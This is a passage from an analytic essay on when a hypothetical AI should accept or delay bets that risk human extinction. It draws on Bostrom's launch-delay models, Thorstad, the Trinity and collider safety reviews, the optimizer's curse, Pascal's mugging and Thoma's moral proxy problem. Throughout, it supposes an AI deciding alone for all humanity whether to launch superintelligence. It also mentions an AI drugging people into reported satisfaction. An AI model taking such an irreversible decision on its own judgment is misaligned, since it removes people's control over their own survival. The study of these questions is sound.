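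Real tests make mistakes, which lowers the value of waiting. With a test that is right 80% of the time, the expected value of waiting falls from 56 years to 51.2. If the test is right less than two-thirds of the time, waiting is worth nothing, because even after a bad result the AI would put the chance of survival above 50% and accept the bet.

Being able to learn more before deciding can also make a cautious AI more willing to bet. An AI with square-root utility needs a 71% chance of survival to accept the doubling bet, so it would refuse at 60%. If it could wait, it would accept if the chance turned out to be 90%. It would value waiting and then choosing as highly as a guaranteed 52 years.

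### When learning changes nothing

In the long-life bet, a 90% chance of survival gives 1,260 expected years and a 30% chance gives 420. A risk-neutral AI accepts in both cases, since refusing gives only 40 years. Learning which chance is correct would not change its decision, so the information is worth nothing to it. The information would be valuable to the much more risk-averse AI considered earlier, because that AI accepts only if the chance of survival is at least 70%.

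Waiting also loses far more when the prize is so large. At a 2.5% annual death rate, a risk-neutral AI would count each year of delay as a loss of about 20 expected years of life per person. One person in 40 dies and misses a bet worth 840 years on average, which is a loss of 21 years per person, while everyone gains about one year of ordinary life. Delay is worthwhile only if it improves the odds by at least 1.4 percentage points a year.

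It therefore matters whether safety research improves the odds of survival or only reveals them. Research that makes a system safer gives this AI a reason to wait, but research that only shows the system is dangerous gives it no reason to stop unless the chance of survival is below about 3%.

### Opportunities that come later

The AI may also have a reason to refuse a bet if something good is likely to happen later anyway. Suppose everyone alive after the decision will later gain another 200 years, perhaps from a medical discovery unrelated to the bet. Refusing the doubling bet then gives 40 + 200 = 240 years, while accepting at a 60% chance of survival gives 0.6 × (80 + 200) = 168. An AI that would have accepted the bet without this later gain should now refuse it.

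It matters whether the later gain is a fixed amount or scales with what people already have. The last row of the table shows the case where a later discovery multiplies everyone's remaining years by six.

| Later opportunity | Refuse | Accept at 60% | Break-even survival chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 48 | 50% |
| 200 more years each | 240 | 168 | 86% |
| Six times as many years | 240 | 288 | 50% |

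If the gain from a later discovery scales with the length of humanity's future, a risk-neutral AI still bets. Winning doubles the number of years the discovery will multiply, so the later opportunity raises the value of winning and of refusing by the same factor. The rounds in Cowen's game work this way, so the prospect of further rounds never gave Bankman-Fried a reason to stop. If the gain is fixed, winning the bet does not increase it, but losing destroys it.

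Future gains will probably include both fixed and proportional ones. A cure for ageing would give everyone alive at the time about the same benefit, however long they already expected to live. A growing civilisation with twice as many people might settle twice as many planets. But a very small fixed gain is enough to change the decision. At a 60% chance of survival, the AI should refuse the doubling bet if people can expect more than 20 further years from all later opportunities combined, even if it doesn't know what those opportunities will be.

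### How long to wait for a safer launch

Bostrom studies a case in which waiting does improve the odds. In his *delay model*, launching superintelligence at time *t* carries a risk of killing everyone that starts at *p*₀ and falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances. The death rates before the launch and after a successful one, *m*₀ and *m*₁, are the same as in his go/no-go model. If *k* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, the expected years per person are

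E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) ÷ *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*kt*)) ÷ *m*₁.

The first part is the life people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and the length of life afterwards. Expected years are highest if the AI launches when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *k*).

If the risk is already lower than this, the AI should launch immediately. The table gives this threshold and some of Bostrom's optimal delays.

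| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Delay from 20% risk | Delay from 50% risk | Delay from 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast progress both favour an early launch. When progress is very slow, people die while the risk hardly changes, and when it is very fast, the work of reducing the risk is soon done. Waits are longest when the initial risk is high and progress is moderate. Discounting can lengthen them considerably. With no discounting, an AI facing a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year should launch immediately, but at a 3% discount rate it should wait 29 years.

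The model's threshold for an acceptable risk of extinction is 19% at a 10% rate of progress because it assumes that many people would die during a delay. A constant annual death rate of 2.5% gives the right average lifespan, but it implies that 200 million people would die in the first year of waiting. The actual number is about 62 million, or 0.8% of the population, because most people now alive are decades from death. Putting the actual death rate into Bostrom's formula lowers the threshold from 19% to about 6%. From a starting risk of 20%, the best delay rises from eight months to roughly ten years. People now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but that makes little difference over a decade. Bostrom's short delays at this rate of progress therefore depend heavily on a simplification that overstates the current death rate about threefold.

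The case for a short delay is stronger. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for an extra year or two to make advanced AI safer. If the risk of extinction started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, a two-year delay would lower it to 16.2%. In a population of eight billion, that would prevent about 300 million deaths in expectation, while about 124 million people would die during the delay. This benefit depends on safety improving during those two years.

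### Pausing once the system exists

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once a system is ready to launch, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help with their work. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after that point, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years and 2% a year thereafter. The calculations also assume a 3% discount rate, mild risk aversion and a life after launch that is twice as good as life before it.

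In this scenario, the AI should launch at once if the initial risk is 1%. It should pause for 3.6 months if the risk is 5%, for 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and for 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. Each of these pauses ends exactly when Bostrom assumes that progress slows. The result makes sense, but the lengths of the pauses mostly reflect his guesses about the phases, so they are not independent evidence for a pause of about a year.

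If the AI can also speed up the system's development, doing so is often the best choice in Bostrom's model. Suppose the system is five years away, the risk falls by 5% a year until then, and the initial risk is 50%. The best plan is to skip the five years entirely and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarises this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives reasons to be less sure about hurrying. It compares taking a learning period of fixed length early or late on the same development path. Stronger models may make safety research more productive later, and later findings have less time to go out of date. But the systems along the way can be dangerous too, and learning early protects people from more of that danger. If research is equally productive at every stage and its findings carry over fully to later models, learning first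 is best. Bostrom's model, by contrast, puts all the danger from AI at the launch, so rushing through the earlier stages carries no risk of its own.

### A policy instead of a date

Safety research can also reveal how dangerous a system is. Bostrom's *safety-test model* starts when the system is ready, with seven possible values for the risk of extinction, from 1% to 99%. The AI assigns them equal probability, so the average risk is 50%. Researchers then reduce the risk in phases, as before, and test the system each time they cut the risk by another fifth.

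The tests are crude. If the risk at the time of a test is 30%, the system has a 30% chance of failing it. The AI uses each result to revise the probabilities of the seven values. By the first test, research has lowered the average risk to 40%. A pass lowers the AI's estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. The AI then decides whether to launch or keep working, taking into account what later tests might show.

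Bostrom compares the best policy of this kind with the best launch date fixed in advance. The three scenarios below differ in their progress after the initial 1.3-year burst. The waits and risks are averages.

| Scenario | Fixed date: wait, risk at launch | Policy with tests: wait, risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Ready now, then 5% progress a year | 3.9 years, 22.9% | 5.1 years, 20.6% |
| Ready now, then 10% progress a year | 6.3 years, 15.4% | 4.2 years, 16.9% |
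| Ready in five years, then 5% progress a year | 1.3 years, 20.2% | 3.2 years, 17.3% |

The policy gives a higher expected utility in every scenario, but it isn't always more cautious. In the second scenario, the AI launches two years sooner on average and accepts slightly more risk. The policy allows an early launch if a system keeps passing its tests and a long delay if it keeps failing, whereas a fixed date is the same in both cases. The policy can't do worse than a fixed date, because the AI could always ignore the tests and launch on that date. This is Arrow and Fisher's inequality with many decisions instead of two.

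The gains from testing are small, from 0.06% to 3.6% of expected utility across Bostrom's eight scenarios. He attributes this partly to how rare and insensitive the tests are. He also stresses that tests are useful only if the people in charge would delay a launch after a bad result. A company that had already promised its investors a launch date would benefit much less from them.

### Waiting for the sake of the species

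In both of Bostrom's models, the downside of waiting is individual deaths. On an impersonal view that gives most weight to humanity's survival, the main downside is the risk that some other disaster will end the species first. Bostrom cites Binder's simple 2021 model of this trade-off, in which the AI should stop waiting when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk of extinction.

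Suppose a launch would succeed with a probability of 80% this year and 82% next year. Waiting raises the chance of success by 2.5% in relative terms. The AI should wait if the risk of extinction from other causes during the year is lower than about 2.5%, and launch if it is higher.

Under this rule, the AI should wait much longer than under Bostrom's. If the risk from launching superintelligence falls by 10% a year and the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, the AI should launch only when the launch risk falls to about 0.9%. Starting from 20%, that takes 29 years. But if safety stops improving while some background risk remains, the AI should launch however poor the odds are, because humanity would otherwise go extinct eventually. This assumes that only superintelligence could ever reduce the background risk.

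On this view, the value of survival depends on what happens afterwards. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) uses a simple model in which every century of human existence has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which equals the value of four centuries if the risk is 20% per century and 999 centuries if it is 0.1%.

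Suppose the AI can take a bet that adds ten centuries' worth of value if humanity wins and does not affect later risks. If the extinction risk is 20% per century, the expected future is worth four centuries if the AI refuses and 14 if it bets and humanity wins, so the break-even survival chance is 4/14, or 29%. If the risk is 0.1% per century, the break-even chance is 999/1,009, or 99%.

Many people who worry about extinction think the danger is high now but will fall if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Thorstad calls this the *time of perils* hypothesis. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century thereafter, his formula makes the future worth about 640 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the future is worth only about 15. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, he concludes that people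 who warn of high risks may have been supporting their opponents' case.

Pessimism about the coming centuries is a poor reason to hurry by a few years. In his model, a successful launch that permanently reduced the risk from 20% per century to 0.1% would raise the value of the future from four centuries to 999. An AI that had to choose now or never would therefore launch even with a 0.4% chance of survival. But a risk of 20% per century is only about 0.2% a year. If the AI can wait and safety improves by 10% a year, then under Binder's rule it should keep working on safety until the risk from launching is down to about 2%.

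### When waiting loses

Waiting does not always preserve a useful option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which studies when companies should adopt AI, cites three conditions from earlier work on investment: a credible right to act later, a limited possible loss and a meaningful decision still to make. For instance, an AI that waits for a test result must still be able to take the bet afterwards. In the first example, where waiting was worth 56 years, a 50% chance that the offer would expire before the result came would cancel the advantage over accepting now.

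A rival can also end the wait by acting first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities. It links the payoff from deployment to the time spent on safety research, and derives when developers would deploy by comparing the leader's payoff with the follower's. A similar comparison applies to the doubling bet. If a rival might take the bet for everyone at the same 60% average chance of survival, waiting is still at least as good as accepting now. But if the rival's attempt would have only a 40% chance, waiting is worse than accepting now once the rival is more than one-third likely to move first. Each developer may think its own system is safer, and so may have a reason to hurry.

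A middle course is to run a pilot. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a company pays a limited cost to learn how well a system works for it, and decides about full deployment later. An AI could do the same with an extinction bet only if a failed pilot could not kill everyone, because running a pilot with that risk would already mean taking the bet.

The people who die during a delay also suffer an irreversible loss. On a person-affecting view, this weakens the comparison with wild land, where only development is permanent, to a degree that depends on the death rate. Bostrom considers a breakthrough that would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. Fewer people would then die during a 50-year wait for a safer launch than would die during a ten-year wait at today's death rate. If wars or new weapons doubled the death rate instead, the best pause would be shorter, falling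 from 6.3 years to 2.6 in the phased scenario above at an initial risk of 80%.

Someone who plans to wait may also keep putting off the decision. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always decides to wait another minute. The people in charge of a launch could behave the same way, especially if they were always young and healthy enough to prefer a later date. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but a single AI deciding for everyone would have no competitors. It would need to decide in advance what evidence would be enough to stop waiting.

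Waiting can also make the odds worse. Bostrom warns that if developers stop building advanced AI while hardware and algorithms keep improving, progress could be explosive when the pause ends, and people would have had less experience of living with weaker systems. The AI would then have let people die during the delay and would still face a more dangerous launch.

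## How far the stated odds can be trusted

Waiting for better odds is useful only if the AI can tell what the odds are. The doubling bet and the long-life bet come with exact chances of survival, but a real AI would have to estimate those chances, and the size of the prize, from theories, models and calculations, any of which could be wrong.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what someone should believe after reading a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, the full risk is

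P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The overall risk of extinction is the sum of two parts. The first is the chance that the report's argument is sound, multiplied by the risk if it is sound. The second is the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the risk if it is flawed. Suppose the report puts the risk at one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. The second part is then 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the risk in the report. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths rises from eight to about 80,000.

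One in 1,000 is a reasonable guess for the chance that the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The 1% risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to support. In their example, Ord and colleagues assume that a flawed argument leaves a one-in-1,000 risk, which makes the total about one in a million. If it left a one-in-a-million risk, the total would be only two in a billion. The AI therefore has good reason to distrust a very small number, but it can't use the formula to calculate a reliable replacement.

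Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, for risks in general, an error could just as easily make the risk look too high as too low. But when a report puts the risk close to zero, the true figure can't be much lower, so allowing for error should raise the estimate. By the same reasoning, it should lower an estimate close to 100%.

The stated odds can be wrong because of errors in the background theory, in the model that applies it to the case, or in the calculations. An AI might make far fewer arithmetic errors than people do, but it could still rely on a false theory or a model that omits something important.

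### Trinity and "three in a million"

The first atomic bomb test, codenamed Trinity, took place in July 1945. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) traces the fear that such a bomb might ignite the atmosphere to Edward Teller, who raised it at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942. The fear was that the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to ignite the surrounding air, until the fire spread across the planet.

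Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* contains a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical division. Bethe recalled that Robert Oppenheimer raised the possibility of the bomb igniting the atmosphere with his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe worked through the problem and found ignition incredibly unlikely, and Emil Konopinski later reached the same result with a more careful calculation. Before the test, Enrico Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe worried instead that the bomb might fizzle.

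The figure of three in a million comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her as saying that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the figure as the probability of disaster. Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability and that ignition was "simply impossible". He also thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and later said that Compton never saw the calculations. Horgan's postscript gives the odds as one in three million, which is one-ninth of Buck's figure.

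The figure of three in a million is therefore better evidence of the risk Compton would accept than of anything the physicists calculated. Bethe's answer implies that the risk is zero if his argument is sound, but the second part of the formula still adds the risk from a possible flaw in that argument. If the chance of a flaw were one in 1,000 and a flaw meant a 1% risk, the total would be ten in a million, over three times Compton's limit.

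Those figures are probably too high for this argument. Bethe (1946) explained that radiation would carry heat away from the explosion far faster than nuclear reactions could replace it. As a separate check, he pointed out that the same elements do not react explosively in stars, where temperatures are much higher. He admitted that this check also relied on theory, because nobody had measured the temperature inside a star. The physicists who did the detailed calculations still wanted further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

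Nine years after Trinity, weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo test to release four to eight megatons. It released 15. They had underestimated the yield because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord and colleagues use the case to show that experts can get the physics wrong even when they know the stakes are high. But the designers were wrong by a factor of two to four, and Bethe thought the margin against igniting the atmosphere was enormously larger. The AI should therefore consider both how likely an error is and how large it would have to be to change the AI's decision.

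### The collider reviews

Later, some people worried that particle colliders might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, or "strange matter" that converted everything it touched into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

One analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the analysis, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each would mean a 0.3% chance that at least one was wrong. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The safety case relied partly on the Earth's survival, but nobody could have observed anything else, since people exist only on planets that have survived. Tegmark and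 Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year. The conclusion was right despite the flaw, so an AI that finds a mistake in a safety case should not assume that the danger is real.

Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would not destroy the Earth, each of which would still apply if the previous one failed. Several theories imply that such black holes would decay at once. If they did not decay, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have shown whether charged ones were dangerous. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer to swallow the Earth than it will naturally last, or similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Because the three arguments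 are independent, they are much less likely to all fail than any single one is.

Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability of disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference, and argues that the estimate is far more likely than that to contain a mistake. Without a published probability, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable risk. They supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that only one in 10,000 safety arguments as good as this one is seriously flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive, the risk is then acceptable only if the chance of disaster, given a flawed argument, is below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further evidence and asked for more analysis.

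The request was sensible with so much at stake, but it was weak evidence that the collider was dangerous. When a proof of safety fails, people still have any other reasons they had for thinking disaster unlikely. The collider has since run for years without harming anyone, which rules out a high risk of disaster on each run but cannot show whether the risk was one in a million or zero.

Critics of the method object that it would forbid people to drop a pencil, since no proof that this is harmless can be certain. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a way for a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel. This reply does not apply to an AI launch, because people have described in detail how a launch could cause human extinction and how one could prevent it.

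### Choosing the best-looking plan

An AI that compares many plans will tend to choose one that it has overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens even when the estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average. If three options are equally good and the estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors, the option with the highest estimate will be overestimated by an average of 0.85 standard deviations. With 30 options the average rises to about 2, and with 1,000 to about 3.2.

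The effect is weaker when some options really are better than others. Smith and Winkler first reported that the average for three options falls to 0.22 if each is one standard deviation better than the next. The following year they corrected this figure to 0.54, because an error in their simulation had understated the effect.

Suppose an AI has several plans for taking the doubling bet. Each gives humanity a 40% chance of survival, so the AI should refuse them all. But it does not know the true odds. It estimates them independently for each plan, is equally likely to arrive at 20%, 40% or 60%, and accepts if any estimate is 60%. The more plans it considers, the more likely it is to accept a bad one. The chance is one in three with one plan, 1 − (2/3)³, or 70%, with three plans, and 98% with ten.

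The same mistake does much less harm if people can recover from it. A government might choose among ten new crops, each with a 40% chance of doubling the usual harvest and a 60% chance of failing. Planting one loses a fifth of a normal harvest per season on average. If officials notice the problem after three seasons and go back to the old crop, the country loses about 1.5% of what it would have grown over 40 years. An AI that makes this mistake with the doubling bet cuts everyone's expected years from 40 to 32, a loss of 20%, and there is a 60% chance that nobody survives to learn from it. If humanity does survive five such bets, it will have a record of five wins whether the chance of winning each was 40% or 90%, so survivors can't use that record to tell which odds were right.

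Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what the agent already knows about similar options. Suppose plans of this kind have an average survival chance of 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, while the errors in the AI's estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points. If both are normally distributed, the AI should keep only 10²/(10² + 20²), or a fifth, of the difference between its estimate and the average. A plan with an estimated survival chance of 75% then has an adjusted chance of 40 + 0.2 × 35, or 47%, and the AI refuses it. If the errors had a standard deviation of only 10 points, the adjusted chance would be 57.5% and the AI would accept.

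An AI that makes this adjustment still maximises expected life-years, so the adjustment is not risk aversion. But it requires a sensible starting average, and nobody has a record of earlier superintelligence launches from which to calculate one.

*The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the curse inflates the estimate for the chosen plan, but that the choice may still be right. If the AI can judge all its plans equally well, the best-looking one is still the best choice among them. But the AI can also refuse every plan, and an inflated estimate can make a plan look better than refusing when it is worse.

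### Errors about value

The AI may also be wrong about what the prize is worth to people. If each extra year is worth a fraction *v* of an ordinary year today, the doubling bet breaks even at a survival chance of 40/(40 + 40*v*), and the long-life bet at 40/(40 + 1,360*v*).

| Value of each extra year | Break-even survival chance, doubling bet | Break-even survival chance, long-life bet |
|---|---|---|
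| 1 ordinary year | 50% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 5.6% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 23% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 75% |

Uncertainty about *v* alone does not make a risk-neutral AI cautious. If it thinks values of 1 and 0.01 are equally likely, it uses the average, about 0.5, and accepts the long-life bet at a 5.5% chance of survival. Errors call for caution when they tend to favour the bet, as they do when an AI searches among many possible futures. For example, an AI that judges futures by how satisfied people report being might choose one in which a drug makes everyone report satisfaction.

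The AI could also undervalue what extinction would destroy. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that people care nothing about humanity's survival after their own deaths, and a 10% chance that they value it the same as 100,000 more years of their own lives. The average is 10,000 years. If humanity survives whenever the AI refuses, the break-even chance in the long-life bet rises from 2.9% to 88%. The less likely possibility determines the result because it involves so much more value. The calculation is legitimate, but a dishonest person could exploit an AI that reasons this way.

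### Promises from people who may be lying

In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk the mathematician Blaise Pascal into handing over his wallet, which holds 10 livres. Pascal thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the mugger would keep a promise to repay him, so the mugger offers to bring back 2,000 times the money, or 20,000 livres, the next day. Pascal refuses because he doubts that the man has that much.

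The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep any promise, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal values 10 livres as much as one happy day, so the offer has an expected gain of about 99 days, and he gives up the wallet.

A larger promise should usually be less believable, because a liar can name any number, while an honest person can promise only what they can deliver. Pascal was therefore right at first to lower his belief as the promise grew. His mistake was to then give a single probability for any promise before he knew what it would be.

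How quickly belief falls as the promise grows also matters. If the chance that a promise of *N* days is true is *c*/*N*, for some constant *c*, the expected gain is *c* days however large *N* is, and the mugger achieves nothing by raising the offer. If the chance falls only in proportion to 1/√*N*, the expected gain keeps growing and a large enough promise will succeed.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a "leverage penalty", which lowers the probability of a claim as the number of people it would affect rises. The encyclopedia entry *Pascal's mugging* notes Yudkowsky's objection that the penalty could make an agent dismiss claims that are probable enough to act on. He has a point, since an engineer with a working asteroid defence could affect eight billion people, and an AI should still be able to believe the engineer after checking the design and seeing it tested. It should be more suspicious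 of large promises that nobody can check, especially from someone who would benefit from being believed.

Suppose a company that wants to launch its system tells the AI that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving and gaining 1,400 years. The AI thinks there is a 10% chance that this is true and expects extinction otherwise. Launching is worth 0.1 × 0.9 × 1,400, or 126 expected years, so the AI accepts. If the AI were more sceptical and refused, the company could promise 14,000 years instead. If the AI gives this promise a 2% chance of being true, launching is worth 252 expected years, but at 0.2% it is worth only 25, and the AI refuses.

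A mugger can also make threats. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that an agent can deal with threats by committing in advance to ignore blackmail and to accept only trades that benefit both sides. This does not help with Bostrom's mugger, who claims to offer such a trade. The AI still has a practical reason to refuse large promises it cannot check, since accepting one would encourage people to make more.

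In Russell (2022), *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected utility, and the two consider how far this would protect him from future muggings. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint in a pub. He appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and to the minuscule chance that everyday actions could affect it, without claiming magical powers. If Pascal could check these facts himself, doubting the mugger's honesty would not help, and he would have to decide whether to accept fanaticism.

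### How much caution errors justify

An AI that maximises expected life-years can make all these corrections, and they can lead it to refuse bets that it would otherwise accept. Suppose it estimates the chance of survival at *s*, but thinks there is a 20% chance that this estimate is worthless, in which case it would put the chance of survival at 10%. The corrected chance is then 0.8*s* + 0.02. The AI now needs an estimate of 60% instead of 50% to accept the doubling bet, but only 1.1% instead of 2.9% to accept the long-life bet. Doubt lowers the second threshold because the fallback figure of 10% is well above the break-even chance.

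Doubts about the prize affect the long-life bet more. If winning has only a 10% chance of bringing 1,400 years and otherwise brings 80, the average is 212 years and the break-even chance is 19%. With a 1% chance of 1,400 years, the break-even chance rises to 43%. It can't rise above 50% as long as winning brings at least 80 years. Allowing for error can therefore protect people from careless or dishonest offers, but it won't make a risk-neutral AI demand a 99% chance of survival when it has good reason to believe in the prize.

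An AI can be just as wrong about what will happen if it refuses a bet. Compton weighed the risk of igniting the atmosphere against the danger of Nazi rule, but according to Inside Science, Germany had mostly given up on building a bomb by 1942. Other dangers are easy to underestimate. Bethe wrote in his 1946 article that atomic war was an immeasurably greater danger than an error in the physics of ignition.

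The AI also cannot avoid the problem by doing nothing. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities whenever inaction is one of the options. It also argues that taking the danger from AI seriously is not a case of Pascal's mugging, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. An AI could likewise argue that engineered pandemics or nuclear war are likely enough to count as reasons to launch.

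On the impersonal view, if the future is large enough, the break-even chance of survival for a bet is close to humanity's long-run chance of surviving without it. Errors in estimating that long-run chance can therefore greatly change which bets the AI would accept. Suppose the AI estimates it at 90%, but thinks there is a 30% probability that it has overlooked some danger and the chance is really 40%. The weighted average is 75%, so the AI would accept a bet with a 76% chance of survival, which it would have refused if it had relied on the 90% estimate alone.

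## Whose attitude to risk the AI should act on

Suppose the AI has good reason to believe that the doubling bet has a 60% chance of survival. Someone who counts every year of life equally would accept the bet, but someone with square-root utility would refuse because they need a 71% chance. They agree about the facts, so better evidence would not settle their disagreement. An AI deciding for both of them has to act on some attitude to risk, which it could get from the people affected, from its designers or from a moral theory.

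### Standing in for one person or for many

The philosopher Johanna Thoma calls a general version of this difficulty the *moral proxy problem* (*Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, 2022). An artificial agent that is not itself morally responsible acts on behalf of people, but it is often unclear which people. A self-driving car might act for its owner, who would otherwise have been driving, or for the designers and regulators who decide how thousands of cars behave. Thoma calls individual users such as the owner *low-level agents*, and designers and regulators *high-level agents*.

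An individual and a regulator can reasonably prefer different options. In one of Thoma's examples, which resembles Zhao's disease outbreaks, a rescue centre can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three and otherwise save nobody. Thoma thinks someone who faces this choice once may reasonably save the one person for certain. But for a regulator who sets one rule for 100 such choices, the risky option saves 150 people on average instead of 100, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

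In her other example, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. A careful driver might stay in lane to rule out two deaths. Over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane kills 300 people on average. Changing lanes kills 200 on average, with about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250.

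A self-driving car that acts for its owner may be risk-averse, while one that acts for a regulator should minimise expected deaths. Risk-averse cars would almost certainly kill more people overall, but risk-neutral cars would make choices their owners reject and would give companies and governments control over decisions that drivers used to make. Thoma points out that engineers usually build artificial agents to maximise the expected value of some objective. That attitude to risk is sensible for a regulator, but engineers rarely acknowledge that they are taking the regulator's side.

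An AI that could accept an extinction bet would be the highest-level agent, since it would decide for everyone at once. Thoma's argument still doesn't show that it should be risk-neutral, because that argument, like Zhao's, requires many choices with independent results.

How much this matters depends on the correlation between results. If each of *n* bets has a variance of σ² and every pair of bets has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

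σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

For a single risky rescue, the standard deviation is 1.5 lives. Over 100 independent rescues, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.15. If the rescues have a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because the same storm hampers several teams, it falls only to about 0.5, and more rescues cannot bring it below 0.47. In an extinction bet, everyone lives or dies together, so the correlation between people is 1 and adding more people does not reduce the spread.

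The low-level view does not fit extinction bets either, because an AI can't accept such a bet for the people who want it and refuse it for everyone else. Car owners, by contrast, could each choose their own risk setting, which Thoma considers a promising way for a society to stay neutral when reasonable people disagree.

### Choosing for someone else

A simpler case is a decision made for one person. Thoma (2023), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, asks what attitude to risk a decider should use if rational people can differ in how much risk they accept. Her example is a choice between two treatments for a patient. One certainly costs the patient two years of life, and the other has a 10% chance of costing 18. The risky treatment costs only 1.8 years on average, but a patient who values every year equally might still prefer to lose two for certain. Thoma describes three positions the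 decider could take:

- *Deferential*: use the patient's own attitude to risk.
- *Required*: use one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality or strong caution, whoever the patient is.
- *Permissive*: use any reasonable attitude, including the decider's own.

Deferring to patients respects their autonomy, but the decider needs to know what they would want. Buchak argues that when this is unknown, the decider should use the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable, since nobody could fault them for being too careful within those limits. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* notes that she did not at first explain why people could fault a decider for being too bold but not for being too careful. This gap is serious for extinction bets, because a woman with a year to live could reasonably complain if an AI refused the long-life bet at a 95% chance of survival.

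The philosopher Luc Bovens defends choosing more cautiously for others than they would choose for themselves. Someone deciding for others may reasonably feel unable to let a terrible outcome happen when they are responsible. This attitude is understandable in a doctor, but designers would have to choose whether to give it to an AI. If an AI may act on its own attitude to risk, its designers in practice choose how much risk everyone bears.

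Thoma thinks the case for deferring to people's risk aversion depends a lot on why they are risk-averse. Suppose the doctor gives a cautious patient the risky treatment and it works, so the patient loses no years. If the patient was cautious only as a strategy for keeping as many years as possible, they got everything they wanted. If they objected to the gamble itself, the doctor deprived them of something they valued, even though the treatment worked. The case for deferring is much stronger for the second patient. Some people would probably object in the same way to an AI that gambled with everyone's life, even if the gamble succeeded.

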